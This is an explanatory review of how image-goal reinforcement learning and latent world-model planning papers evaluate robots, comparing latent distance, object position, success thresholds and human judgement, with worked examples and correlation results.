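# How image-goal reinforcement learning papers measure success: latent distance, object position and human judgement

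## How image-goal agents are trained and scored

An image-goal agent is a program that controls a real or simulated robot and receives its task as a picture of the desired outcome. If the picture shows a puck in the far corner of a table, the agent should push the puck there. Many such agents learn by reinforcement learning, in which the agent receives a number called the reward after each action and adjusts its behaviour to increase the total reward. Ordinary reinforcement learning fixes one task in advance, whereas a goal-conditioned agent takes the goal as an extra input, so a single policy (the rule that turns inputs into actions) can serve many goals. *Do Better Goal Representations Improve Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) credits this idea to work by Kaelbling in 1993 and by Schaul and colleagues in 2015.

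During training, the agent usually tries to bring its camera image close to the goal image, and a neural network computes how close the two are. To score the trained agent, researchers can report the network's distance, check the final positions of the robot's hand and the objects, apply a pass-or-fail rule to those positions, or have a person judge the result. These measures do not always agree. For example, the network's distance can be small even when a puck the robot was supposed to move is still where it started.

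### Why the goal is an image, and why pixels make a poor reward

A goal could also be a list of coordinates, but then someone must choose which objects to list, and something must track them. Nair, Pong and colleagues (2018), in *Visual Reinforcement Learning with Imagined Goals*, point out that such a list gets unwieldy when the number and type of objects vary, whereas an image has the same number of pixels whatever is on the table. Their agent, RIG, trained with two pucks in view and then handled zero, one or two with no change to its input format. However, an image goal specifies everything in the picture, including the pose of the robot's arm if it is visible, whether or not the user cares about it.

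The obvious reward is based on pixel distance, the sum of squared pixel differences between the current and goal images. It works badly because similar arrangements of the world can look very different as pixels. Suppose a square puck covers 10 by 10 pixels on a plain table. Once it is more than its own width from its goal position, exactly 200 pixels differ between the two images, whether the puck is 11 pixels away or 100, so the reward doesn't indicate which way to push it. An arm in the same image may cover thousands of pixels, and its pose then dominates the sum.

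*Know Thyself* (2021) isolates the problem in an experiment with a simulated robot and three objects. The goal image showed one object 10 cm from its starting place, with no robot in the picture, and success meant bringing that object within 1 cm of its goal. The agent was a planner that tried out action sequences in the simulator, so its predictions were exact and only the score could be at fault. The planner succeeded 16% of the time when it used pixel distance as the score, and 95% of the time when the score ignored the robot's pixels. Moving the arm out of view improved the pixel score by removing a large block of mismatched pixels, so the planner tended to do that and leave the object alone.

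Pixel distance works in some settings. In *Few-Shot Goal Inference for Visuomotor Learning and Planning* (2018), reinforcement learning agents shaped a simulated rope of pearls, and pixel distance did about as well as distance in the embedding of an autoencoder (a network that compresses images and reconstructs them). The median final error was 0.54 with pixel distance and 0.59 with the autoencoder. The images were clean and the background never changed. In the same paper, pixel distance was a poor guide on real photographs with unfamiliar objects. Researchers have also used pixel distance as a baseline. *Unsupervised Control Through Non-Parametric Discriminative Rewards* (2018) included an agent rewarded by exp(−‖s − g‖²/σ) on raw pixels, with σ retuned for every environment.

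### The latent-distance reward

The common remedy is to compress both images first and compare the results. An encoder is a network that turns an image into a vector, which the literature calls the image's embedding or latent. The latent distance is the distance between the embedding of the current image and the embedding of the goal image. RIG uses its negative as the reward:

r = −‖e(s) − e(g)‖

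Here s is the current image, g is the goal image and e is the encoder. The reward is zero when the two embeddings are identical and falls as they move apart. Nair and colleagues also tried weighting each dimension of the embedding by the encoder's certainty about it, but plain Euclidean distance worked better.

Everything now depends on what the encoder learned. RIG's encoder is half of a variational autoencoder. The encoder compresses an image s into a latent z, a decoder redraws the image from z, and training maximises

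E[log p(s | z)] − β · KL(q(z | s) ‖ p(z))

The first term measures how well the decoder redraws each pixel. The second keeps the encoder's output distribution q close to a standard normal distribution p, and β sets the balance between them. The training images come from a robot moving at random, with 100 images for a simple reaching task and 10,000 for the others. The agent then practises by drawing an imagined goal from p, acting, and collecting the latent-distance reward. It also reuses stored experience by swapping in new goals and recomputing the reward. The encoder periodically trains further on newly visited images, because the agent may reach places that the random motion never did, where the embeddings could be arbitrary. At test time the user supplies a goal image, which the encoder turns into the latent goal for the policy.

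None of this uses true positions, which makes the method practical on a real robot. It also means that nothing in the encoder's training marks the puck as more important than the arm. The decoder's error adds up over pixels, so an arm that fills a quarter of the image will probably shape the embedding more than a puck that fills a hundredth of it.

Other encoders are designed to capture something closer to the task. *Dual Goal Representations* (2025) treats goal representation as a design question in its own right and builds its representation from temporal distance, roughly the number of steps needed to get from one state to another. The planners that supply much of the 2026 evidence still use plain Euclidean distance between embeddings by default.

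### Latent planners

A latent planner has a world model, a network that predicts the results of actions. Each time it has to act, it uses this model to search for good actions rather than following a policy learned by trial and error.

1. Encode the current camera image and the goal image.
2. Draw a batch of candidate action sequences at random.
3. For each candidate, run the world model forward to predict the embedding at the end of the sequence.
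4. Keep the candidates whose predicted embedding lies nearest the goal embedding, draw a new batch around them, and repeat for a fixed number of rounds.
5. Execute the resulting actions, or the first few of them, take a new camera image and start again.

Steps 2 to 4 are the cross-entropy method, a standard search procedure that gradually narrows its sampling to candidates with low values of ‖ẑ − z_g‖², where ẑ is the predicted final embedding and z_g is the embedding of the goal. RIG's reward is the negative of the same distance, unsquared, so both kinds of agent try to minimize latent distance to the goal.

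Two planners come up often. *DINO-WM* (Zhou, Pan and colleagues, 2024) froze DINOv2, an image encoder that other researchers had trained on a very large photo collection, and trained only the predictor. The encoder divides an image into a 14 by 14 grid and describes each patch with 384 numbers, about 75,000 in all. *LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) trained the encoder and predictor together from scratch on recorded images and actions, without rewards, and represented each image with only 192 numbers. The smaller embedding makes planning much faster. *Representation Geometry Matters for Planning with JEPA World Models* (Hu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) timed a single plan on one task at about 1.2 seconds for LeWorldModel and 91 seconds for DINO-WM.

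LeWorldModel's training objective has two parts:

‖ẑ_next − z_next‖² + λ · SIGReg(Z)

The first part trains the predictor to match the embedding of the next frame. On its own, it has a trivial solution called collapse, in which the encoder maps every image to the same vector and every prediction is perfect. The second part, SIGReg, weighted by λ, prevents this by pushing the whole collection of embeddings Z towards a bell-curve spread in all directions. If the encoder collapsed, the latent distance to any goal would be zero, and an agent that never moved would get a perfect score on that measure.

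In its standard setting, LeWorldModel draws 300 candidate plans per round and keeps the best 30. It runs 10 rounds on most tasks and 30 rounds on one. Each plan covers 25 time steps, and the agent carries out the whole plan before observing the scene again. An episode allows 50 actions, so the agent plans twice. Maes and colleagues set each task by starting the agent at a state from a recorded trajectory and using the image from 25 steps later as the goal, which guarantees that the goal is reachable.

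The two kinds of agent can fail in different ways. RIG gets its reward at every step from actual camera images, while a planner scores only the last step of a prediction, and that prediction may be wrong. *Latent Projection for Latent Planning* (Jang and Ryoo, 2026) lists three ways planning can fail: the embedding may lack information the task needs, the predictor may drift over the length of the plan, or nearness in the embedding may not mean nearness to the goal. Only the first and third can affect an agent like RIG. A result about a planner is therefore evidence about the latent-distance reward only to the extent that one can rule out predictor error as the cause.

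### The test tasks

Most of the planner results come from five simulated tasks.

- **Push-T:** a pusher, drawn as a dot, slides a T-shaped block across a flat surface to a target position and angle.
- **Cube:** a robot arm picks up a cube and puts it down at a target place.
- **Reacher:** an arm with two joints, moving in a plane, takes up a target pose.
- **Two-Room:** a dot travels from one room to a point in the other through the only door.
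- **PointMaze:** a ball with mass and momentum rolls through a walled maze to a target point.

Only Push-T and Cube contain an object separate from the agent's body. In the other three environments, only the agent moves, so it cannot match its own pose to the goal image while neglecting an object. Good agreement between latent distance and success on Two-Room is therefore weak evidence that the two would agree on Cube.

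### Four ways to score an episode

Researchers score the end of an episode by latent distance, hand and object distance, a success test or human judgement. These measures differ mostly in what researchers need to compute them.

| Measure | Needed in simulation | Needed on a physical robot |
|---|---|---|
| Latent distance | Final image, goal image, encoder | The same |
| Hand and object distance | The simulator's internal variables | Joint sensors for the hand; a tracking system or a ruler for each object |
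| Success test | The same variables and a tolerance | The same instruments and a tolerance |
| Human judgement | Rendered images and a viewer's time | A viewer at the robot, or video |

Latent distance takes no extra computation, since the agent already calculates it. But the score and the training signal come from the same encoder, so neither reflects anything the encoder does not capture. Raw values from different encoders are also not comparable, because a distance between vectors of 192 numbers and one between vectors of 75,000 have no common unit.

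Hand distance is how far the robot's hand ends from its place in the goal image, and object distance is the same measure for each object separately. Computing them requires privileged state, meaning true positions and angles that come from the simulator or from instruments and that the agent does not see. For Cube, the simulator holds 22 such numbers, which Hu and colleagues reduce to nine: the hand's position, the gripper's rotation and opening, and the cube's position. On a real robot, the hand's position can be read from the joints, but there is no such reading for a puck, so Nair and colleagues measured their puck's final distance manually.

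The choice of formula matters for objects that have no single position, such as the rope of pearls. *Few-Shot Goal Inference for Visuomotor Learning and Planning* shifts the two ropes to a common centre of mass, then averages the distance between matching pearls, so a rope with the right shape in the wrong place scores perfectly. That suits a task about shape, but the score would mislead anyone who read it as a distance on the table.

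A success test is a rule that turns privileged state into pass or fail, such as "cube within 4 cm". *ACDC* (2026), a paper on robotic manipulation, writes the usual form of the rule as ‖φ(s) − g‖ ≤ ε, where s is the true state, g is the goal, φ picks out the part of the state that counts, and ε is the tolerance. *ACDC* also uses the rule as a reward, which is 0 within the tolerance and −1 outside it. An image-goal agent cannot be trained on this reward without access to φ(s), which is privileged state.

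The choice of φ determines which parts of the state the success test compares with the goal. According to Jang and Ryoo, Cube's test covers only the cube, regardless of where the arm is; Push-T's test covers the pusher as well as the block's position and angle; and Reacher's test covers every joint angle, so placing the fingertip correctly is not enough. The goal image in Cube still shows the arm, and the embedding may well encode it. If so, an episode can pass with a large latent distance because the cube is at its goal position but the arm is elsewhere, or fail with a small one.

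To interpret a success rate, readers need to know when the test is applied and how often an agent that does nothing would pass it. First-hit success counts an episode if the test passes at any moment, while final-step success counts it only if the test passes at the end. If a block slides through its target and out the other side, the episode succeeds only under the first-hit measure. The zero-action baseline, which is the success rate of an agent that does nothing, can be above zero because a goal taken from 25 steps later in a recording may be close to the start. Jang and Ryoo encountered this problem on PointMaze, where a ball moving at random often gets stuck in a corner, which leaves the start and goal close together and inflates the success rate. They drew their test pairs from expert trajectories instead.

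Human judgement means a person compares the outcome with the goal picture. Zhou and colleagues, for instance, print start, goal and final images side by side for several planners, which lets readers check the results quickly. A viewer may notice faults that no scoring rule covers, such as a cube resting on its edge. But viewing takes time, and few people can tell 3 cm from 5 cm in a small image.

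### A worked example: the hand and the puck

These measures should catch embedding-only matches, which are episodes that end with a small latent distance although the agent did not achieve the intended outcome. Simple arithmetic shows how these can occur even when the encoder has no obvious flaw.

Suppose the hand starts 30 cm from its position in the goal image and the puck starts 10 cm from its own. If the embedding records both positions accurately and weights them equally, the latent distance is √(hand² + puck²), which starts at √(30² + 10²), or about 31.6.

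| Outcome | Hand distance (cm) | Object distance (cm) | Latent distance | Mean of the two distances (cm) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 30 | 10 | 31.6 | 20 |
| Only the hand moves home | 0 | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| Only the puck moves home | 30 | 0 | 30 | 15 |

An agent that moves its hand into place but leaves the puck where it started cuts the latent distance by 68%. The mean of the true hand and puck distances falls by 75%, so a paper that averages the two would report an even better result, even though it measures them from privileged state. The squared latent distance, which planners minimise, falls by 90%. An agent that moved the puck into place but left its hand out of place would cut the latent distance by only 5%.

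Object distance alone reveals the failure, because it is 10 cm both before and after the agent acts. A success test on the puck's position also reveals it if the tolerance is below 10 cm. With a tolerance of 12 cm, this agent would pass, and so would one that never moved.

The latent distance in this example is also a poor guide to what the agent should do next. Suppose the hand is at its goal position and the puck is 20 cm away. To push the puck, the hand has to travel to it, which raises the latent distance from 10 to √(400 + 100), about 22. A planner that scores only the end of its plan can still choose to push if the plan is long enough to include both the push and the hand's return. If the plan is too short for the return, staying put scores best.

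## What the papers report

Nair and colleagues scored RIG in three ways in one paper, and each measure would miss a different kind of failure.

### Three measures of RIG

In simulation, Nair and colleagues set the simulator to a goal state and gave the agent a picture of it. After the episode, they read the true positions and computed how far the objects, "including the arm", ended from their goals. Their curves plot this final distance against training steps, averaged over five training runs. The score doesn't use the encoder, so an agent can't improve it just by exploiting a quirk of the embedding.

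The weakness is that one number covers both the hand and the puck, so an agent that only moves its hand to the goal can improve the score a lot, as in the hand-and-puck example above. How much depends on how far each can be from its goal. *Skew-Fit* (Pong, Dalal and colleagues, 2020) reused the pushing task, with the hand's goals in a 10 by 10 cm square and the puck's in a 30 by 20 cm rectangle. The hand can then be at most 14 cm from its goal and the puck up to 36 cm, so the puck would probably dominate a pooled average. Nair and colleagues give no dimensions for the 2018 version.

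Nair and colleagues also compared RIG with an "oracle", an agent that received true positions as its input and its reward. RIG came close to the oracle on most tasks and beat it on the task with two pucks. The researchers suspect that the oracle's reward has local minima in that task, where every small move lowers the reward although a better outcome exists. A hand resting at its goal beside an unmoved puck could be one example, so matching the oracle is only weak evidence that RIG learned to push.

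The puck's position was unavailable during training on the physical robot, so the learning curve for real pushing shows the return on the latent reward, the sum of the latent-distance rewards over a test episode. This return improved steadily over about 25,000 time steps. However, an agent that learned only to move its hand to the goal position, and to get there sooner, could also produce an improving curve. The encoder also keeps training, so early and late points on such a curve may not be on the same scale.

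For the final robot result, Nair and colleagues manually measured how far the puck ended from its goal in 15 test episodes. RIG's mean distance was 4.5 cm (standard deviation 2.5 cm), compared with 14.9 cm (standard deviation 5.4 cm) for the baseline, which learned from pixel distance. This is the best evidence in the paper that RIG moves real pucks to their goals, because the measure uses only the puck's position, not the encoder's output or the position of the robot's hand.

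Nair and colleagues don't report how far the puck started from its goal, so the baseline's 14.9 cm might mean that it pushed the puck badly or that it hardly pushed it at all. They don't report a success rate either, and one can't be calculated from the mean and standard deviation. With a tolerance of 5 cm, anywhere from one to twelve of the 15 episodes could have failed, and with a tolerance of 10 cm, at most two could have.

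Nair and colleagues also compared three rewards by training RIG with plain latent distance, the certainty-weighted version, and mean squared pixel difference, keeping everything else fixed. They scored all three by true final distance. On the pushing task, plain latent distance clearly beat the weighted version and led to faster learning than the pixel version. Over three simulated tasks, it matched or beat both. They guess that the weighted version did worse because the encoder's variances are sometimes tiny, which makes some rewards enormous and learning harder.

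The pixel version was at a disadvantage because RIG's imagined goals exist only as latents, so the decoder had to turn each one into an image for the pixel comparison. If the decoder blurred or left out the puck, the puck would be missing from the pixel reward too. The comparison is good evidence that latent distance was the best of these three training signals, but it is less informative about how much of the improvement came from the puck, because the score again combines the arm with the objects.

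### Which parts of the state count

Skew-Fit changes how an agent chooses its practice goals but otherwise keeps RIG's latent reward. To score it in simulation, Pong and colleagues drew goal images evenly from all valid states and reported the final distance to the true goal state. According to their appendix, this is the distance from the object to its goal for pushing a puck and picking up an object, and the difference in angle for the door. None of these measures includes the hand's position or a success threshold. The pushing curves in the two papers therefore measure different quantities, because RIG used a pooled score in 2018 and Skew-Fit used a puck-only score in 2020.

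Even a pure object distance can mislead when averaged. In the picking task, three quarters of the test goals show the object in the air and the rest show it on the table. An agent that slid the object without ever lifting it could do well on the table goals, and the average would combine those results with its failures on the others.

Pong and colleagues had a second measure that helps here. They counted how often each agent picked the object up while practising. For the earlier methods, the rate of pickups hardly rose after the first 100,000 steps, and only Skew-Fit increased it significantly. They had combined most of those methods with RIG, so these agents were also training on latent distance, and they went on doing so without learning to handle the object more. The main cause was probably the choice of practice goals, since pictures of a lifted object rarely came up without Skew-Fit.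 Still, a falling latent distance to such goals would have revealed none of this. (For a real door, where they couldn't easily measure the angle, a person judged the last state by eye.)

*Unsupervised Control Through Non-Parametric Discriminative Rewards* introduces DISCERN, an agent that receives a reward only after the last action of an episode. The reward is the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the final and goal images, which measures how closely the two vectors point in the same direction. Negative values are set to zero. The embeddings come from a network trained to use the final image to pick the true goal from a set that also contains four decoys.

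An episode succeeds if, in the last frame, every dimension that the agent can control differs from its goal value by no more than 10% of that dimension's range. In two Atari games, those dimensions are the horizontal and vertical position of the player's character. In simulated control tasks, they are quantities such as joint angles, excluding any that the agent can't influence. The evaluation used 100 goals per control task and 20 trials per goal.

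A tolerance of 10% on either side is loose enough that a success rate near 12% in the games Seaquest and Montezuma's Revenge doesn't indicate skill. One variant, trained without the learned reward, reached 12% of the goals in Seaquest and 11.4% in Montezuma's Revenge, which the researchers describe as comparable to acting at random.

The researchers also plotted success for each dimension separately. In the cartpole task, where a cart moves along a track with a pole hinged to it, DISCERN learned to match the cart's position but not the pole's angle. In the finger task, it matched the pose of the finger but not that of the free-spinning piece the finger can flick. On a harder manipulation task, every method's overall success rate was negligible, but the breakdown showed that DISCERN had learned to control several dimensions.

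In the finger result, as in the hand-and-puck failure, the agent matched its own body and neglected the object. The guessing game is a plausible cause. If the cart's position or the finger's pose is usually enough to tell the goal from four decoys, the embedding can leave out most of the rest. This tendency is a fault when the user wants the ignored part of the picture matched, but the researchers present it as a strength in Seaquest, where DISCERN matches the submarine and ignores the fish, which the player can't control.

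The last environment for DISCERN is a maze that the agent sees in first person. The agent learned to roughly reproduce where the walls and horizon appear in the goal image, but it didn't reach the position and viewpoint from which the image was taken. This is the closest any of these papers comes to plainly describing an agent that matched the goal's appearance without achieving the goal. However, the evidence consists of averaged final frames, with no success rate or embedding similarity for the episodes, so readers can't confirm that the agent matched the goal only in the embedding.

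### Latent and physical distance in one table

Nair, Pong and colleagues (2019) present latent and physical measures side by side in *Contextual Imagined Goals for Self-Supervised Robotic Learning*. Their agent, CC-RIG, is a version of RIG for scenes that vary. Its encoder also receives the first image of the episode, which lets it separate fixed features, such as the object's colour, from changing ones, such as its position. The reward is still latent distance. For the simulated tasks, they say only that they evaluate against known underlying state values, so it is unclear whether the measure includes the robot's hand.

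The CC-RIG paper reports four distances between the final state and the goal for a real robot that pushed varied objects around a bin. Two are latent distances, one computed with CC-RIG's own encoder and the other with a plain variational autoencoder, presumably the kind that RIG uses. The third is the distance between the object's centre in the final image and its centre in the goal image, both marked by hand. This is different from the pixel distance that some agents use as a reward. The fourth is the physical distance in centimetres.

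| Measure | RIG | CC-RIG | Reduction | CC-RIG, unfamiliar objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent distance, CC-RIG's encoder | 2.37 ± 0.97 | 1.66 ± 0.63 | 30% | 1.51 ± 0.71 |
| Latent distance, plain autoencoder | 2.41 ± 0.93 | 2.17 ± 0.88 | 10% | 1.91 ± 0.87 |
| Marked object distance in the image | 93.9 ± 41.7 | 56.8 ± 34.5 | 40% | 53.1 ± 24.9 |
| Physical object distance (cm) | 17.1 ± 8.2 | 14.0 ± 6.9 | 18% | 11.5 ± 2.9 |

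CC-RIG does better on all four measures, including latent distance computed with the encoder it didn't train with. This is mild evidence that latent distance ranks agents sensibly, at least when one is clearly better.

The reductions range from 10% to 40%. The last two rows both track the object, yet their reductions differ by about as much, so the range isn't good evidence that distance in the embedding disagrees with the object's actual position. The first three rows are means over 40 episodes per method, while the physical distance is a median over 10. With so few episodes and so much spread, the 3.1 cm gap between RIG and CC-RIG is no larger than its margin of error. The gap in the marked image distance, which comes from people marking photographs, is more than four standard errors, so it is better evidence that CC-RIG's objects ended closer to their goals.

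A median miss of 14 cm is also far from success on most tests, but readers can't tell that from a latent distance of 1.66. RIG missed by 17.1 cm here, against 4.5 cm in the 2018 experiment with a single puck. Readers can see from the centimetres that the new setting was much harder, which they could not have seen from latent distances produced by two separately trained encoders.

### Thresholds in the reward and in the test

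Some agents get a reward only when the latent distance falls below a threshold. Khazatsky, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *What Can I Do Here?*, used the reward

r = 0 if ‖z − z_g‖ ≤ ε, and −1 otherwise

where z and z_g are the current and goal embeddings and ε is a fixed threshold. They chose it because a pass-or-fail reward encourages the agent to finish the task instead of hovering nearby. The agent first learns from recorded data and then practises in a new scene. On a simulated drawer-opening task, this practice raised its success rate from about 60% to over 90%.

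To get those rates, Khazatsky and colleagues took goal images from expert trajectories and checked whether the final state matched the state in the goal image "within a chosen threshold". This test uses privileged state, so the encoder can't inflate the rates. However, they don't give the threshold or list the variables it applies to, so it's unclear whether a drawer left ajar would pass.

The agent and the test therefore have separate tolerances, one in latent space and one in physical units, and these may not match. If ε is too large, an agent can collect the full reward in episodes that fail the test, and more training won't correct this. *ACDC* avoids this mismatch by using the success rule itself as the reward.

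In *Wish You Were Here*, Davchev, Sushkov and colleagues (2021) train agents to plug an audio jack into a socket with two simulated robot arms. They point out that a robot can end within ε of the target configuration and still have failed to insert the plug, so even an accurate distance isn't enough. The agents receive a reward on practice goals when the embedding distance falls below a similar threshold, while a separate reward from the simulator covers the actual task. They work from the simulator's state, not images, so the result bears only indirectly on image goals.

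To fix this, they collected the final states of successful runs and drew the agent's goals from them. They counted an attempt as successful when the agent came within a threshold distance of its target. The success rate was 98.8% for bringing the two cable tips near each other and 78.9% for complete insertion. For a task like this, the threshold has to be small enough to distinguish a plug in the socket from one resting against its rim.

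### Success rates for planners in 2026

Newer work on latent world models mostly reports success rates. *Beyond Action Prediction* (Du, Du et al., 2026) presents an agent called HIJP. One network, trained on recorded trajectories, outputs an action from the current and goal embeddings. A world model predicts the next embedding, which the first network uses to output the next action. After five rounds, the agent carries out the five actions and takes a new observation. HIJP is not a reinforcement learning agent, nor is it a latent planner in the sense used here, because it does not search.

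Du and colleagues compared HIJP with several latent planners, including LeWorldModel and DINO-WM, on Two-Room, Reacher, Push-T and Cube. They count an episode as a success only if it meets the simulator's success condition, and they state that they use no latent-distance threshold. It is unclear from this wording whether the condition must hold at the end of the episode or only at some point during it.

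The evaluation used goals 10, 25, 50 or 75 steps ahead, with budgets of 25, 50, 100 and 100 actions respectively, and ran 50 episodes for each combination of task and difficulty. The 25-step level is the original LeWorldModel setting. Across all tasks and difficulty levels, HIJP succeeded in an average of 86.8% of episodes, DINO-WM in 78.0%, LeWorldModel in 70.9% and random actions in 20.6%.

Some of the success rates are less impressive when compared with those of random actions, which succeeded in 66% of the easiest Two-Room episodes and 68% of the easiest Cube episodes. PLDM, another latent planner, averaged 52% on Cube, compared with 44.5% for random actions. With goals 50 steps ahead, PLDM scored 28% and random actions 26%. An imitation-learning baseline averaged 1.0% on Reacher, below the 8.5% for random actions.

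A success rate counts both a cube that ends just outside the tolerance and a cube that never moved as zero, so it doesn't show how an episode failed. Du and colleagues treat progress towards the goal in latent space separately from success. This is sensible, because the latent measure can then add detail about the course of an episode without affecting whether the episode passed.

### Reporting practice compared

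| Paper | Training signal | Reported measure | Hand and object | Moment of scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nair and colleagues, 2018 (RIG) | Latent distance at every step | Simulation: true distance. Robot: latent return and puck distance | Pooled in simulation; puck alone in the final robot test | End of episode; every step for the return |
| *Unsupervised Control Through Non-Parametric Discriminative Rewards* (DISCERN) | Embedding similarity at the last step | Share of goals matched within 10% of range | Pooled in the pass rate; separate in the breakdown by dimension | Last frame |
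| Nair and colleagues, 2019 (CC-RIG) | Latent distance at every step | Simulation: based on true state. Robot: two latent and two object distances | Object alone in the two object distances; unspecified in the simulation text | Final state on the robot |
| Pong and colleagues (Skew-Fit, simulated) | Latent distance at every step | True distance or door angle, no threshold | Object alone | Final state |
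| Khazatsky and colleagues (simulated) | Latent distance below a threshold | Success rate, tolerance not given | Not specified | Final state |
| Davchev and colleagues | Embedding distance below a threshold, plus a task reward | Success rate from distance to the target | Depends on the task | When the agent comes within the threshold |
| Du and colleagues (HIJP) | Recorded actions and next embeddings | Success rate from the simulator's own condition | Depends on the task | When the condition is met, within 25 to 100 actions |

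None of these papers relies on latent distance alone. The researchers used the simulator's true state when they had one, and reported latent distance mainly for physical robots. The weaknesses are more often in the details of the physical measure, such as an unstated tolerance or a single distance that combines the positions of the hand and the object.

### The case for latent-distance curves

Plotting a latent curve requires only the camera the agent already uses. To plot puck distance throughout RIG's real training run, someone would have had to stop the robot after each test episode and measure the distance, or build a system to track the puck. In the 2019 experiment, the researchers computed latent distances for 40 episodes per method and measured physical distances for 10, which gives an idea of the effort involved.

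The curve is also informative when the success rate stays at zero, because an agent may slowly improve for hours while still failing every episode.

Latent distance is most useful for finding faults, especially alongside even a few physical measurements. If it stays flat during training, the agent isn't optimising its own reward, and the first things to check are the learning algorithm and the exploration. If it falls while the object stays put, the agent is optimising well and the fault is more likely in the reward. With a latent planner, comparing the predicted final embedding with the embedding of the actual camera image also shows how far off the predictor was.

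Nair and colleagues add another easy check in the 2019 paper. They look at the decoder's reconstructions from the latents, reasoning that good reconstructions show that the latents hold enough information about the scene. This would catch an encoder that left out the object altogether, but not one that records the object's position accurately while giving it little weight in the latent distance.

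A falling latent-distance curve is evidence that the optimisation works, but it takes another measurement to establish that the agent did the task. In the hand-and-puck example, suppose latent distance is divided by its value at the start of the episode, so that every curve begins at 1. An agent that moves only its hand to the goal position would lower the curve to 0.32, which looks like good progress. Nair and colleagues separate the two claims in their 2018 result for real pushing. They report "steady progress at optimizing the latent distance" and base their claim about the puck on ruler measurements.

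### How often failures were hidden

Evaluation sections can show which failures a measure would miss, but not how often those failures happened. Counting embedding-only matches requires the final latent distance and the final object distance for each episode, and none of these papers reports such pairs. The 2019 robot experiment comes closest, but its table gives only averages, so many of the 40 episodes could have been such matches, or none. DISCERN's breakdown shows how often the agent missed each dimension, but not the reward it received when it did.

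RIG's real-world pushing task is the only case where a latent curve can be checked against later measurements, and the result was good. The latent return improved, and the pucks then ended 4.5 cm from their goals on average. This was one task with 15 episodes, and the distances were measured only at the end of training, so they can't show whether the puck's accuracy improved along with the curve or only late in the run.

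## How closely latent distance follows the physical state

Researchers can also test how closely latent distance follows the physical state without running an agent. For each of many pairs of recorded images, they compute the distance between the two embeddings and the distance between the two true states, then check whether the two distances are correlated across pairs. This test uses only the encoder, so its result applies equally to a latent planner and to a reinforcement learning agent rewarded with the same embedding. Most measurements so far are of the LeWorldModel and DINO-WM encoders.

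### Metric leverage

Hu and colleagues use a quantity they call metric leverage to explain how an embedding can record the physical state accurately even though that state has little effect on the latent distance.

The embeddings of many images form a cloud of points. Its principal directions are perpendicular axes, ordered by how widely the cloud spreads along them. Write c_j for an embedding's coordinate along axis j, measured from the centre of the cloud, and λ_j for the variance of that coordinate. The squared distance between two embeddings is then a sum over the axes:

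‖z − z′‖² = Σ_j (c_j − c_j′)²

The metric leverage of direction j is the expected size of its term in the squared distance, E[(c_j − c_j′)²], for two embeddings drawn independently. Expanding the square gives E[c_j²] + E[c_j′²] − 2E[c_j]E[c_j′]. The coordinates have mean zero, so the last term is zero and the other two each equal the variance λ_j. The leverage is therefore 2λ_j, and the direction's expected share of the squared distance is λ_j divided by the sum of all the variances. A direction along which the embeddings vary little has little effect on the distance, even if it encodes the puck's exact position.

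A decoder has no such limit, because it can multiply a weak coordinate by a large number. Hu and colleagues turn this into a proof by constructing an example:

1. Let the embedding consist of d_z independent numbers drawn from bell curves. The first d_z − d_q of them have variance 1 and nothing to do with the task. The last d_q have variance α².
2. Let the state q be those last d_q numbers divided by α. A decoder that divides by α recovers the state perfectly.
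3. The squared latent distance is A + α²B, where A comes from the irrelevant numbers and B = ‖q − q′‖² is the squared state distance.
4. A and B are independent, with variances 8(d_z − d_q) and 8d_q. The covariance of A + α²B with B is therefore 8α²d_q.
5. Dividing that covariance by the two standard deviations gives the correlation between squared latent distance and squared state distance:

ρ = (1 + (d_z − d_q)/(α⁴ d_q))^(−1/2)

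As α shrinks, ρ approaches zero, yet the decoder stays perfect.

Hu and colleagues describe the Push-T state with six numbers: two for the pusher's position, two for the block's position, and the sine and cosine of the block's angle. With these six state dimensions and LeWorldModel's 192 latent dimensions, ρ is 0.18 at α = 1 and 0.002 at α = 0.1.

The value at α = 1 is more relevant because SIGReg pushes the embeddings towards an equal spread in every direction. Even when the state's directions have the same spread as the others, the 186 irrelevant directions account for most of the latent distance, so it follows the state only weakly. For a correlation of 0.7, the state's directions would need about 2.3 times the spread of the others, which would give them 15% of the average squared distance.

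The construction proves that this can happen, but it doesn't show that a real encoder behaves this way. It also assumes that the state occupies a few linear directions of its own, which matters on Push-T.

### A bound on choosing the wrong candidate

Hu and colleagues also derive a limit on the harm that a weak correlation can do to a latent planner. Suppose the planner chooses among M candidate action sequences for one start and one goal. Let ρ be the correlation, across those candidates, between the true squared latent distance to the goal and the true squared state distance to the goal. Let s_q be the standard deviation of the squared state distances. The squared state distance of the chosen candidate then exceeds that of the best candidate by at most

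2 s_q √(M(1 − ρ)) + (a term that grows with prediction error)

The second term is zero if the predictor is exact. If ρ is also 1, the planner picks the best candidate.

The bound is very loose. With LeWorldModel's 300 candidates and a correlation of 0.9, the first term alone is 2√30, or about 11 standard deviations. If the candidates' squared distances followed a bell curve, the best and worst of 300 would typically be about six standard deviations apart, so the bound doesn't rule out choosing the worst one. To guarantee one standard deviation, the correlation would have to be above 0.999.

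The theorem is loose because its proof allows for a worst case in which all the disagreement between the two distances falls on two candidates, the chosen one and the best one. Real disagreement is probably spread over many candidates. The theorem helps separate the two sources of error, but researchers can't use it to decide how high the correlation needs to be. Its ρ also applies only to candidates that share a start and a goal, whereas the measured correlations below come from image pairs drawn across a whole dataset.

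### Measured correlations

Hu and colleagues compared latent and state distances for 1.12 million pairs of held-out images per task. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when both distances put the pairs in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated. They also trained probes, regression models that predict the state from a frozen embedding. A probe's R² is the share of the state's variation that the probe explains.

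| Task | Rank correlation, LeWorldModel | Rank correlation, DINO-WM | Mean probe R², LeWorldModel | Mean probe R², DINO-WM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T | 0.13 | 0.70 | 0.923 | 0.867 |
| Reacher | 0.18 | 0.46 | 0.999 | 0.990 |
| Cube | 0.00 | 0.46 | 0.811 | 0.845 |
| Two-Room | 0.41 | 0.85 | 0.995 | 0.997 |
| PointMaze | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.999 | 0.998 |

DINO-WM's latent distance follows the state more closely than LeWorldModel's on every task except PointMaze. The amount of state information in the embeddings doesn't explain the difference. On Push-T, a linear probe reads the state more accurately from LeWorldModel's embedding than from DINO-WM's, although LeWorldModel's latent distance correlates far less with the state. On Cube, the probe recovers each coordinate of the cube's position from LeWorldModel's embedding with an R² of about 0.99, yet the correlation is zero.

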